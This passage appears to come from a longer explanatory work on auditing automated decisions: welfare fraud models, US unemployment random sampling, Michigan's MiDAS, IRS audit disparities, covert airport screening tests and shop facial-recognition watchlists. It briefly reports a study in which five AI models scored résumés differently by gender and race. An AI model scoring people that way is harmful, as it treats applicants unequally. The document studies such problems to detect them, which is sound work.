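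The agency gave a different reason for stopping. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. It had no plans to bring the model back because it now received absence data from employers, which let it check directly whether a parent was at work instead of guessing from the kind of person who applied.

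Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen (2026), later examined how seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan, guard against ethnic discrimination in their decisions. It found that the agencies mostly reacted to incidents and did too little to look for risks in advance. The Swedish government agreed that this created a considerable risk that discrimination would go undetected.

### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

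Both agencies have argued that publishing details of their models would help people avoid checks. The argument is strongest for the exact inputs, their weights and the threshold, because a fraudster who knew that a particular answer on the form raised the risk score could give a different one.

The UK department also has a case for withholding some group results. People who request advances under false details can choose what age to claim, and they could use a table of flag rates by age to decide. The department expected some bias against older claimants because fraudsters often pretend to be over 25 to get a higher payment. It blacked out the age results in the 2024 analysis but published a table of them in July 2025, so it evidently came to consider the risk acceptable.

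The argument is much weaker in Sweden, where the agency declined to explain how results by sex or foreign background could help anyone avoid a check. It also refused to say how many people the model had flagged, and once refused to give the journalists information it had already published in its annual reports.

The agency supported its case for secrecy with high estimates of fraud. Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2023) used random checks to estimate that the agency had wrongly paid out 13.8 percent of its 2021 spending on the benefit, and attributed 57 percent of the wrong payments caused by claimants to intentional errors. According to Lighthouse Reports, the caseworkers who made the checks did not investigate intent. The agency counted an application as fraud if it contained at least two wrong days. Nearly a quarter of the applications with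 mistakes met that threshold, but a four-day cutoff would have reduced the share to just over 6 percent. The random sample was therefore good evidence of how often parents made mistakes, but not of how many were trying to cheat.

An agency can, without revealing how to get a low score, publish the number of claims it scores and flags, the hit rate, the error rate in a random control group, the sample sizes and the delays for honest claimants. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions already publishes comparable figures for whole benefits. The National Audit Office reports that the department overpaid 8.5 percent of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, and attributes most of the fall from 9.7 percent to less fraud involving earnings.

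Random checks also offer some protection if the details do leak, because someone who learns how to get a low score can still be picked by chance. The chance for any one person is small, about one in 900 in the Swedish data. But if many people learned how to get a low score, the error rate among low-scoring claims in the control group would rise, and the agency would know that its model needed replacing.

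## Random checks in US unemployment insurance and income tax

The Swedish agency's random checks revealed bias in its model because an inspectorate and two news organizations chose to analyze them. In US unemployment insurance, federal rules require every state to re-investigate a random sample of its decisions each week, and the Labor Department publishes the error rates. This program, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, covers both refused and paid claims, so it can find wrongful refusals that nobody appealed. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, also audits a random sample of income tax returns.

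### How the weekly samples work

States run unemployment insurance under federal oversight. The random checks grew out of a study of benefits paid in six metropolitan areas in 1979 and 1980, which found far more errors than earlier reports had. The Labor Department began the checks in five states in 1981 and made them mandatory everywhere in 1987. The mandatory program covered only payments until 2001, when investigators began checking refusals too.

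U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Operations Handbook* (2009) sets out the procedure. Each week the state compiles a list of its payments and three lists of refusals, one for each kind:

| Kind of refusal | Typical reason |
|---|---|
| Monetary | The person earned too little or worked too few hours before losing the job |
| Separation | The person quit without good cause, or the employer fired them for misconduct |
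| Nonseparation | The person was not looking for work, turned down a suitable job or did not report income |

Software then picks cases at a fixed interval from a random starting point. If a list holds 118 refusals and the state needs four, the interval is 29.5. If a random number supplied by the Labor Department makes the eighth refusal the first case, the software adds the 38th, 67th and 97th. State staff therefore cannot choose the sample to avoid decisions they would rather not reopen.

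The investigators work in a unit that must be independent of the staff whose decisions it checks. They contact the claimant, the employer and anyone else with relevant information, then decide the case again. Unlike fraud investigators, they may not choose cases based on tips, because that would distort the error rate. When they find a mistake, the state must officially correct it unless state law prevents this, for example because the decision has become final.

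According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, the ten states with the smallest workloads sample 360 payments a year and the others 480. Every state also samples 150 refusals of each kind. In the 2024 reporting year, investigators nationwide completed checks of 23,107 payments and 23,149 refusals.

The checks of refusals are less thorough than the checks of payments. Investigators look only at the reason the state gave, so if the state refused someone for quitting, they do not examine whether that person had earned enough to qualify. In 2024 they also failed to interview the claimant, even by mail or email, in 56 percent of monetary cases, 50 percent of separation cases and 41 percent of nonseparation cases, compared with 19 percent of payments. The checks probably miss some wrongful refusals because only the claimant could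 have explained what was wrong.

### Wrongful refusals that nobody appealed

*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), reports that between 9 and 19 percent of all refusals over the past ten years were wrong. In 2023 the error rate for monetary refusals was 11.26 percent. States issued about 1.43 million monetary refusals that year, so the sample implies that roughly 161,000 were wrong. NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) gives the 2020 error rates for all three kinds of refusal: 17.68 percent for monetary, 10.25 percent for separation and 13.11 percent for nonseparation.

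These rates include refusals whether or not anyone appealed. The U.S. Department of Labor also calculates an adjusted rate, which leaves out wrongful refusals that the state had corrected or an appeal had reversed before the investigators finished. Comparing the two rates shows how well appeals and the state's own corrections were catching errors. If 10 percent of refusals were wrong and the adjusted rate was 8 percent, these two routes would have caught a fifth of the errors by then.

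A claimant would have trouble noticing some of the mistakes. States normally count a person's wages in the first four of the last five completed quarters. Most must also check a more recent period if those wages fall short. O'Rourke cites a Labor Department finding that only 39 percent of people refused for low wages in these states received a decision about the more recent period.

In California, investigators found an error in 97 percent of monetary refusals, but only 26 percent of the refusals were wrong. Nearly three quarters of the errors involved mishandling the second test for people who would have failed it anyway. Like the mismatched data in the watchlist audit, the 97 percent figure measures how often the agency failed to follow its procedures, not how many people it should have treated differently.

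Georgia wrongly refused 35 percent of the claims it rejected on monetary grounds, and incorrect wage figures accounted for 98 percent of the errors in its sample. The problem was missing wages, which can result from an employer underreporting pay or wrongly treating an employee as an independent contractor. A reviewer who read only the state's file would see low earnings and approve the refusal. Investigators who ask the worker and the employer have a chance of finding the missing wages. The physicians who reviewed Medicare Advantage refusals had no similar chance of finding missing medical records.

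The state samples are large enough to reveal a problem on this scale but not to examine it in detail. Georgia's rate comes from 146 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so its true rate was very likely well above the national one. O'Rourke also reports that 84 percent of Georgia's refusals were wrong when the agency had recalculated eligibility without considering the more recent period, but that figure comes from only 11 cases. NELP notes that measuring wrongful refusals by race, sex or language would require a much larger sample. If a group made up a tenth of a state's 150 cases, one extra error would raise that group's error rate by almost 7 percentage points.

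The program also publishes dollar amounts, but only for claims that states paid. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* lists $4.55 billion in overpayments for 2025, or 12.65 percent of spending, and $179 million in underpayments. The underpayment figure excludes benefits that people lost through wrongful refusals. A 1998 pilot study estimated that loss at more than 3 percent of regular state benefits, according to O'Rourke. If the share were the same today, the loss would be about $1 billion a year, several times the published underpayments.

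### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a $47 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. MiDAS applied fixed rules to records from claimants and employers, and in many cases no employee reviewed the result.

According to claimants who later sued, one of the system's methods was to spread a person's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, because employers report wages by the quarter but the state pays benefits by the week. If someone earned $6,500 in January and February, lost the job, and claimed benefits in March, the system would average the pay to $500 a week over 13 weeks. The person would then appear to have hidden $500 of income in every week of March.

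The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they did not answer within ten days, the system found that they had committed fraud. This non-response rule was especially harsh on people who had gone back to work, because they had little reason to log in. The state could demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

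Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also showed that the agency had trouble importing data into MiDAS, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed (Government Technology, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*). A claimant could not have known this from the accusation. The state auditor also found that the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice in 2014, which prevented them from appealing in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

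By the auditor's count, only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. Lawyers and advocates who represented claimants saw the pattern across many cases. One of them, Steve Gray, helped expose the false findings and became the agency's director in 2019, according to Bridge Michigan.

The agency eventually reopened cases that nobody had appealed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports 53,633 fraud cases flagged during the period. The first review covered 22,427 of them and cleared 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Representative Sander Levin then called for a review of the rest.

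The 93 percent figure applies to the cases in that first review, which the agency did not select at random from the full 53,633. According to Charette's 2018 account in IEEE Spectrum, the agency found that in a wider group, 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but nearly half of those findings were still wrong.

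Appeals succeeded 92 percent of the time, which was close to the error rate found in the first review. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, the success rate on appeal was much higher than the share of refusals that were wrong.

The number of reversals also does not show how much the harm varied. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency owed a refund in 13 percent of the reversed cases and had paid out $722,093. In many of the other cases, it had not yet collected the penalty. People in those cases could still have spent years with a debt and a fraud finding against them. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people whose money it had taken.

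### Whether the federal samples covered those findings

Federal investigators' methods could have exposed MiDAS quickly. If its fraud findings had made up a fifth of Michigan's nonseparation refusals, about 30 of the 150 cases sampled each year would have come from MiDAS. At an error rate of 93 percent, about 28 of those would have been wrong, which alone would have raised Michigan's rate of wrongful refusals by almost 19 percentage points.

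But the sample could include a finding only if it was in the sampling frame. The Labor Department's handbook, which was already in force when MiDAS began, draws the boundary in a way that splits such findings:

| How the state recorded the finding | In the frame? |
|---|---|
| A new decision refusing benefits because of unreported income | Yes |
| A new decision that replaced an earlier one on the same issue | No |
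| An overpayment notice about earnings that the person did not contest | No, even if a computer match had detected the earnings |
| A decision about a temporary federal program, such as emergency benefits | No |

Federal sampling covered only some kinds of fraud finding, and whether it covered a finding in Michigan depended on how the state agency recorded it. MiDAS searched past claims, and many of its findings there would have changed an earlier decision or led to a demand for repayment.

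The exclusion of uncontested earnings is the most troubling. It makes sense when someone agrees that they were paid for work and forgot to report it, since there is nothing to investigate. But someone who never saw the questionnaire also doesn't contest the earnings. If a state treats a failure to respond as agreement, it both rules against that person and removes the case from the list that auditors sample.

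Investigators might not have counted even a case inside the sampling frame as an error, because they ask whether the state was right to refuse benefits, whereas MiDAS also determined whether the person had lied. Someone who made an honest mistake about a week's earnings could correctly lose that week's benefit and still be falsely accused of fraud. An investigator who examined only the refusal could record that case as proper.

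The Labor Department tests whether each state's frame is complete by comparing the number of refusals in it with an estimate from the state's other reports. If the two differ too much, the department attaches a warning to the results. For separation and nonseparation refusals, however, the estimate starts from a count that, like the frame, leaves out revised decisions. The comparison can therefore detect when a state omits cases it should have included, but it can't detect the absence of revised decisions, because the definitions exclude them from both totals.

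A safer sampling frame would be based on what happens to the claimant. The state could sample from a list of every decision that refused, stopped or reclaimed a benefit or imposed a penalty, whatever its legal category. The list would then cover each new automated system as soon as it began to affect people. The state would also need a separate sample of fraud findings, in which investigators checked the evidence of intent as well as the earnings.

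### Random audits of tax returns

The IRS chooses most of its audits because a return looks suspicious, so it faces the selective labels problem too.

The IRS's National Research Program, started in 2000, audits a random sample instead. An earlier program required examiners to check every line of the selected returns, and the IRS canceled that program's last planned round in 1995 after objections to the cost and the burden on taxpayers. Examiners in the newer program first compare a return with information the IRS already holds, such as employers' wage reports. They can accept some or all of the return without contacting the taxpayer, and ask questions about the rest.

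From tax year 2006, the IRS planned to examine about 13,000 randomly selected individual returns a year. It samples some groups more heavily, such as people with high incomes, and corrects for this when calculating national estimates. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits.

Examiners can still miss the truth in randomly selected cases. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), Guyton and colleagues showed that random tax audits miss much of the evasion by the richest taxpayers, who can hide income in offshore accounts or complex businesses. The results are more reliable for wages and family tax credits, which examiners can compare with other records.

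### Estimating audit rates by race

Taxpayers know when the IRS audits them, but not how often it audits other people. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so it could not directly compare audit rates across racial groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) estimated those rates from about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and some 780,000 audits. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

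They began by estimating the chance that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighborhood. For each racial group, the method multiplies three quantities:

share of people with that surname who belong to the group × share of the group with that first name × share of the group living in that neighborhood

The estimated chance is the result for Black Americans divided by the total for all groups. This calculation assumes that the three facts are unrelated within a racial group, which is only roughly true.

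Guessing each person's race from this number would create many mistakes, so the researchers kept the probabilities and calculated the disparity in two ways. An invented example with 2,000 taxpayers shows the difference. In one group of 1,000, each person has a 20 percent chance of being Black, and the IRS audits 14 of them. In the other group of 1,000, each person has an 80 percent chance, and the IRS audits 26.

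The first method splits each person between the two groups. Someone with an 80 percent chance of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black taxpayer. The Black audit rate is then (0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 26) ÷ 1,000, or 2.36 percent, and the non-Black rate is 1.64 percent, a ratio of about 1.4. This estimate is correct if Black and non-Black people with the same estimated chance face the same audit rate. If the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated chance, the method understates the disparity, because it spreads the Black taxpayers' audits across both groups.

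The second method draws a straight line through the two audit rates, which rise from 1.4 to 2.6 percent as the estimated chance of being Black rises from 20 to 80 percent. Extending the line gives 1 percent for people with no chance of being Black and 3 percent for people who are certainly Black, a ratio of 3. This ratio is correct if the estimated chance is related to audits only through race. If people of the same race are audited more often when they live in mostly Black neighborhoods, for instance because incomes there are lower, the line is too steep and overstates the disparity.

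When both of these patterns are present, the true ratio lies between the two results, here between 1.4 and 3. In the real data the two results were 2.9 and 4.7. The researchers checked for the patterns among taxpayers in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. The bounds still depend on the estimated chances being accurate on average, and on taxpayers elsewhere resembling those in North Carolina. Sampling error adds only a little uncertainty with this many returns.

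### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

The gap came mainly from audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, which supports workers with low and moderate incomes. Among these claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers much more often than others, even though its selection system did not use race.

The researchers found that selecting the returns with the most underpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants, which suggests that greater underpayment does not explain the disparity. They could test this because the National Research Program had randomly audited returns that the normal system would never have selected. They used these audits to train models that predicted underpayment, and then simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit.

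Other goals did produce a gap. One was to maximize the hit rate, the share of audits that change the tax bill. If 60 percent of simple returns contained a $1,000 error and 30 percent of complicated ones contained a $6,000 error, an agency with this goal would audit the simple returns, even though auditing the complicated ones would find three times as much unpaid tax on average ($1,800 per audit instead of $600). In the simulations, the gap also tended to widen when the IRS focused on wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, or limited the number of complicated returns it audited.

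Failures to reply also inflate the hit rate here, because the IRS conducts most audits of this credit by mail and normally denies it if the taxpayer does not respond. An agency that learns from these outcomes will tend to select more people who are unlikely to answer.

The simulations do not prove why the IRS made each past selection, and they cover only claimants of one credit. But they weaken the defense that the IRS was simply targeting unpaid tax.

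In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's early research supported the finding. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits of the earned income tax credit and some other credits, and was changing how it selected these cases. Individual audit appeals could not have prompted this change. Taxpayers could dispute whether they were due the credit, but even if every case had been decided correctly, the IRS would still have audited one group several times as often as another.

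### What random checks cost

The Labor Department estimates that each unemployment investigation takes 10.2 hours. At that rate, the roughly 46,000 cases completed in 2024 would have taken about 470,000 hours, or some 240 full-time jobs nationwide. At an assumed $75 an hour, that is about $35 million, or 0.1 percent of the $33.8 billion that states paid in benefits that year. Each state's 450 checks of refusals take about 4,600 hours a year, or a little over two full-time jobs, and Michigan's settlement would pay for several decades of these checks in one state.

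The larger objection is that random checks burden people who have mostly done nothing wrong. They have to find documents and answer questions because they were selected at random. Claimants in the payment sample may also have to return money if the investigators find an overpayment. People in the refusal sample have more to gain, since the check can get them a benefit they had given up on. A random tax audit brings in less money than an audit of a suspicious return, and some of the taxpayers selected will pay an accountant for help.

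Random audits burden honest people, as ordinary audits do, but the chance of selection is low. With 13,000 audits and about 150 million returns, the National Research Program would audit about one return in 11,500. Agencies can reduce the burden by using records they already hold and by telling people that the choice was random. WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* tells employers that the state randomly selects both paid and refused claims every week.

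Researchers can also reuse the results of random checks to compare selection rules at low cost, without contacting anyone again. Elzayn and colleagues used returns that the IRS had already audited at random to test new ways of selecting audits. Researchers still need new random audits from time to time to update the models, because taxpayers and tax law change.

Staff losses have become the main threat to the random tax audits. The IRS workforce shrank by about a quarter in the first half of 2025, from roughly 102,000 to 76,000 people, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the agency. The remaining examiners have to divide their time between random audits and audits that raise revenue.

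The unemployment program has kept its legal mandate. In December 2025 the Labor Department sent states instructions for completing that year's samples of both payments and refusals (U.S. Department of Labor's *Payment Integrity Information Act (PIIA) of 2019 Reporting Year 2025 Procedures* (2025)). The White House budget office has approved the data collection through August 2028 (U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026)). The department changed only the expiration date and the estimated hours per case in the handbook, so overpayment notices about uncontested earnings remain outside the sample of refusals.

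## Covert tests of airport screening

Random checks of unemployment claims work because wrong decisions are common enough to turn up in a small sample. Bombs in luggage are so rare that an auditor could search a million randomly chosen bags without finding one, and so learn nothing about how often screeners miss them. Airport security agencies therefore use red teams, whose members pose as passengers and try to get fake weapons or explosives past the screeners. The testers know which bags contain the fake items, so they can count every miss.

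Airport screening is partly automated. Officers read X-ray images and search bags, while software marks suspicious areas on body scans.

### The red team before September 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team in 1990 in response to the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. The team had four to eight members at a time. Airlines were responsible for screening at the time, and the FAA's local offices also tested them. To be fair to the airlines, those offices used standard tests with objects that were easy to see on an X-ray. Bogdan Dzakovic, who joined the red team in 1995, said its more realistic tests often found security to be far worse than the standard tests did.

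In 1996, the team planned 60 tests of the X-ray screening of checked bags in Frankfurt. Screeners missed the first 13 fake bombs. The team paused for a few months to let the US airlines improve, then resumed, and screeners missed another 18 before the FAA stopped the tests. By the rule of three, 31 misses in a row imply a detection rate below about 10 percent for such tests, so the remaining 29 would have added little.

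After the September 11 attacks, Dzakovic complained to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles disclosures by government whistleblowers. He alleged that FAA managers had suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) reported the outcome in a letter to the president.

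The inspector general confirmed that the red team had found high failure rates throughout its existence and that screening had not improved in any lasting way. FAA headquarters received the team's reports but did not track whether anyone fixed the problems. It sent letters of correction to airlines but did not routinely share them with the local offices that were supposed to follow up. The Special Counsel concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the program and created a substantial danger to public safety.

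The inspector general did not find a deliberate cover-up. The FAA had expected poor results at Frankfurt and wanted to use them to persuade Congress to pay for better scanners. Its officials in Europe had also trained screeners using X-ray images of the bags they had missed. Nobody told the red team, so Dzakovic could easily have wrongly concluded that the FAA had done nothing.

The Special Counsel accepted these findings but criticized the government's response. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over screening after the attacks, had kept every former red team member out of its new testing program. It did not explain what had happened to the managers who failed to act on the team's reports. Dzakovic complained that the TSA had given him make-work in retaliation.

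### The 2015 and 2017 tests

In June 2015 the results of covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general leaked. The Washington Times (2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, or 96 percent. The TSA's acting head lost his job. The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the TSA had already known about the problem because its own tests had shown similar results (Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*).

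That September, Roth's office completed its report on covert tests at eight airports. The Washington Times reported that it blamed the failures on technology, procedures and human error, but the report kept the failure rate secret. Techdirt's *TSA* quotes Roth describing the results as "consistent across every airport" and notes that the testers had no special knowledge or training. Results from another round of tests leaked in 2017. A source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark." CBS News put it at more than 70 percent, according to Fox News' *TSA agents routinely fail to spot threats, federal investigation finds*.

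These figures do not show that screening improved between 2015 and 2017, because the later tests may have been easier. The testers also chose what to try, as in a judgmental sample, so their results are good evidence of serious weaknesses, but the 96 percent figure does not estimate how often real attackers would get through.

### Threat image projection

Covert tests are expensive, and most screeners rarely face one. Threat image projection tests screeners much more often, using software that inserts a picture of a fictional weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report the threat, the software immediately reveals that it was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without the inserted picture. If the screener doesn't report it, the software records a miss.

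The method is also meant to keep screeners alert. People are more likely to overlook things they seldom see, and a screener might otherwise go a career without seeing a bomb.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.2 million images of fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. It compared the screeners' scores on these images with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who spotted more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. For a screener with the average 79 percent chance of finding it, that would mean a chance of about 85 percent.

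The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. Detection rates were higher for the fictional threats than in the covert tests, probably because some of the images look artificial. Average scores also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10 percent of them a year. The study could not separate the two explanations.

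An individual's score also depends on luck, because some images are much harder than others. Researchers measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year of the data, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals, such as ordering someone to retrain, ideally need 0.9. According to the formula, that takes about 3.9 times as many images, or roughly 360. By the last half-year, most scores were so high that telling screeners apart this well would have taken 728 images, and no screener had seen that many.

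Threat image projection tests only how well screeners read X-rays, so airports still need covert tests to check bag searches and pat-downs.

### Why these tests miss false positives

In a typical covert test, every tester carries a threat, so the only possible results are a detection or a false negative. Two checkpoints that each catch 18 of 20 testers get the same score, even if one searches 3 percent of innocent passengers and the other searches 30 percent. A checkpoint that searched everyone thoroughly might get a perfect score.

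The projection system that Buser and colleagues studied had the same gap. It recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, many of them for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. Some other systems insert complete images of prepared bags between the real ones. These systems can also insert bags known to be harmless, so any alarm on those bags is a known false positive.

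Airports have good reason to concentrate on missed threats, because a missed bomb can kill hundreds of people, while an unnecessary search usually takes a few minutes. Wrong flags do more harm at a benefit agency or on a watchlist, where they can deprive someone of their income or keep them off planes for years.

### Planting innocent cases

To measure false positives in a name-matching system like the terrorist watchlist's, a red team could invent travelers who are not on the list but closely resemble someone who is. Any match would be wrong by design, so nobody would need to investigate whether the traveler was dangerous. This invented example uses 200 test travelers of each kind:

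| Test traveler | Wrongly flagged | Real travelers like this each year | Expected wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, birth date off by a year | 80 (40%) | 2,000 | 800 |
| Same name, very different birth date | 10 (5%) | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Similar name, very different birth date | 1 (0.5%) | 400,000 | 2,000 |

The system does worst on the closest matches, but most of its mistakes affect people who resemble the listed person less, because there are many more of them. The last estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one flag in 200 tests. The true number could be from about 50 to 11,000, so the red team should run many more tests of that kind. The agency would also have to count the real travelers of each kind from its passenger records.

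Planted cases can also test what happens after a system flags someone. Testers could file a complaint for an invented traveler and check whether it leads to a correction. They could also leave a letter to an invented benefit claimant unanswered, which would quickly have exposed Michigan's non-response rule.

But red teams find only the kinds of error they think to test for. Tests with invented travelers would not have revealed the mistake that put Rahinah Ibrahim on the No Fly List, because the error was in a form filled out by an FBI agent, not in the matching software.

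### Matched pairs

A red team can test for discrimination with matched pairs of invented applications that are identical except for one trait, such as nationality. If the system gives consistent results but treats the two applications differently, the trait must be the cause. Real applicants differ in many ways, so the UK's figures on benefit advances could not show whether the higher flag rate for non-UK nationals was justified.

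Suppose a red team submits 1,000 pairs. The system flags only the foreign applicant in 60 pairs and only the citizen in 30, and treats both the same in the rest. The gap is 3 percentage points. If b and c are the numbers of pairs in which only one applicant is flagged, and n is the number of pairs, the margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here it is 1.9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Only the 90 pairs with different results provide evidence of a gap.

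Matched pairs would have exposed the Dutch childcare model's use of citizenship, but not the bias in the Dutch student grant profile, which would have given the same score to two students who differed only in origin. Finding that bias required data on real students.

Synthetic applicants can also reveal differences too small for any one applicant to notice. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai randomly assigned a gender and race to each applicant on about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, then had five AI models score them. The models scored women higher, and Black men lower, than other applicants with similar qualifications. At a given cutoff score, the differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The 1,000 pairs in the example above could easily miss a gap of 1 point. The experiment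 tested the models directly, so an employer's hiring system, with different instructions and human reviewers, could produce larger or smaller gaps.

### Who chooses the tests

Organizations that test themselves have an incentive to make the tests easy. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared covert tests run by TSA staff at their own airports with the same tests run by a headquarters team, covering about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. At checkpoints, the local tests consistently showed higher detection rates, and the gap exceeded the TSA's own limit for reliable data. The TSA had been using the local results to report its performance to the White House budget office.

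GAO saw how screeners could recognize a local test. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. At another, a screener told GAO that staff often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag.

The TSA's Inspection office took more care, choosing airports at random so that its results could apply to airports nationwide. It told the local TSA director only just before testing began. Its teams tested several checkpoints at once and then left, because word spreads quickly after a first test.

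Evidence from the FAA's red team does not show whether warning airports about a test changes the results. In August 1999 the team's manager told members to contact airports before testing explosives scanners, to avoid wasted trips when a machine was out of service. The inspector general found that the failure rate rose slightly afterwards, which might suggest that warnings did not help airports pass. But Dzakovic said that most members had ignored the instruction and that the test objects had become harder to recognize around the same time. Either could have hidden the effect of a warning. The FAA could have measured that effect by choosing at random which airports to warn.

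Warnings can also spread by accident or carelessness. A TSA e-mail once gave staff descriptions of covert testers. Defense Daily reported in 2009 that a senior official tried to recall the e-mail within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the tests had been compromised.

### Who receives the results

A finding is of little use if the people who could fix the problem never see it. In August 2025 Joseph Cuffari, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, sent the secretary, Kristi Noem, an urgent warning based on covert tests. The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that none of them were in the TSA's leadership, and that Cuffari could not discuss the finding with the TSA, which was responsible for fixing the problem.

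The final report came out within the government in November, and the TSA had until January 30, 2026 to respond. It had not responded by March, although Noem had testified that the department had carried out every recommendation. Accounts differ on who knew what. Senator Tammy Duckworth pointed out in a letter that the TSA's acting head had testified to reading the report in November and agreeing with it (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*). Both accounts could be true if the version the acting head read left out the restricted finding.

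The dispute continued in November 2026, when Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that the screening policy had never put travelers at risk (Price (2026), in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*). The public cannot check this claim because the test results are classified.

Even when the right office receives a finding, it may not act. In 2015, the TSA created a process for fixing weaknesses across the agency. Its Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses it had found through covert tests, but by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them. In some cases, the agency took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

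### Whether to publish

Some results should stay secret because a detailed account of what screeners miss would help attackers. The DHS Office of Inspector General's public summary of one set of tests on checked baggage disclosed neither the results nor the three recommendations, according to HSToday. But secrecy also protects officials who ignore the findings, and the office has argued that effective oversight depends on detailed public reports.

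The TSA could publish how many serious findings remain open, and for how long, without describing them. The case for publishing false positive rates is even stronger. A watchlist agency could disclose the share of innocent test travelers it wrongly flagged, and an attacker would learn almost nothing about how to avoid a match.

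## Facial recognition watchlists in shops

Some shops keep their own watchlists and use facial recognition to spot the people on them. An employee adds a photo of someone suspected of theft or violence, and a trained AI model compares it with camera images of everyone who comes in. Employees decide whom to list and whom to approach after an alert. Customers usually learn of an alert only if someone confronts them.

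### From a photo to an alert

Foodstuffs North Island, a cooperative of more than 300 New Zealand supermarkets, describes its system in the *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Staff first enroll a person by loading an image from security footage into the system. The software converts the face into a template, a numerical description of its features, and does the same for each customer who enters. It then scores how similar the two templates are. If the score reaches a set threshold, staff receive an alert, and two trained employees must agree that the faces match before anyone acts.

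Foodstuffs sets its threshold at 93 percent. This percentage is the software's score for how similar two faces are, so it does not mean that 93 percent of alerts are right.

Even very accurate software produces many wrong alerts if it makes enough comparisons. Take an invented chain with 10 million customer visits a year, where each store searches for 500 faces and the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10 million comparisons:

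wrong alerts = visits × faces on the list × false match rate = 10,000,000 × 500 × 1/10,000,000 = 500

Only one visit in 20,000 triggers a wrong alert. But if people on the list make 2,000 visits and the software recognizes them 90 percent of the time, it produces 1,800 correct alerts, and 22 percent of all alerts are wrong. If the chain merges its lists and every store searches for 5,000 faces, wrong alerts rise from about 500 to 5,000. Correct alerts barely increase if few thieves travel between stores, so almost three quarters of all alerts are then wrong.

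### How Rite Aid's system became public

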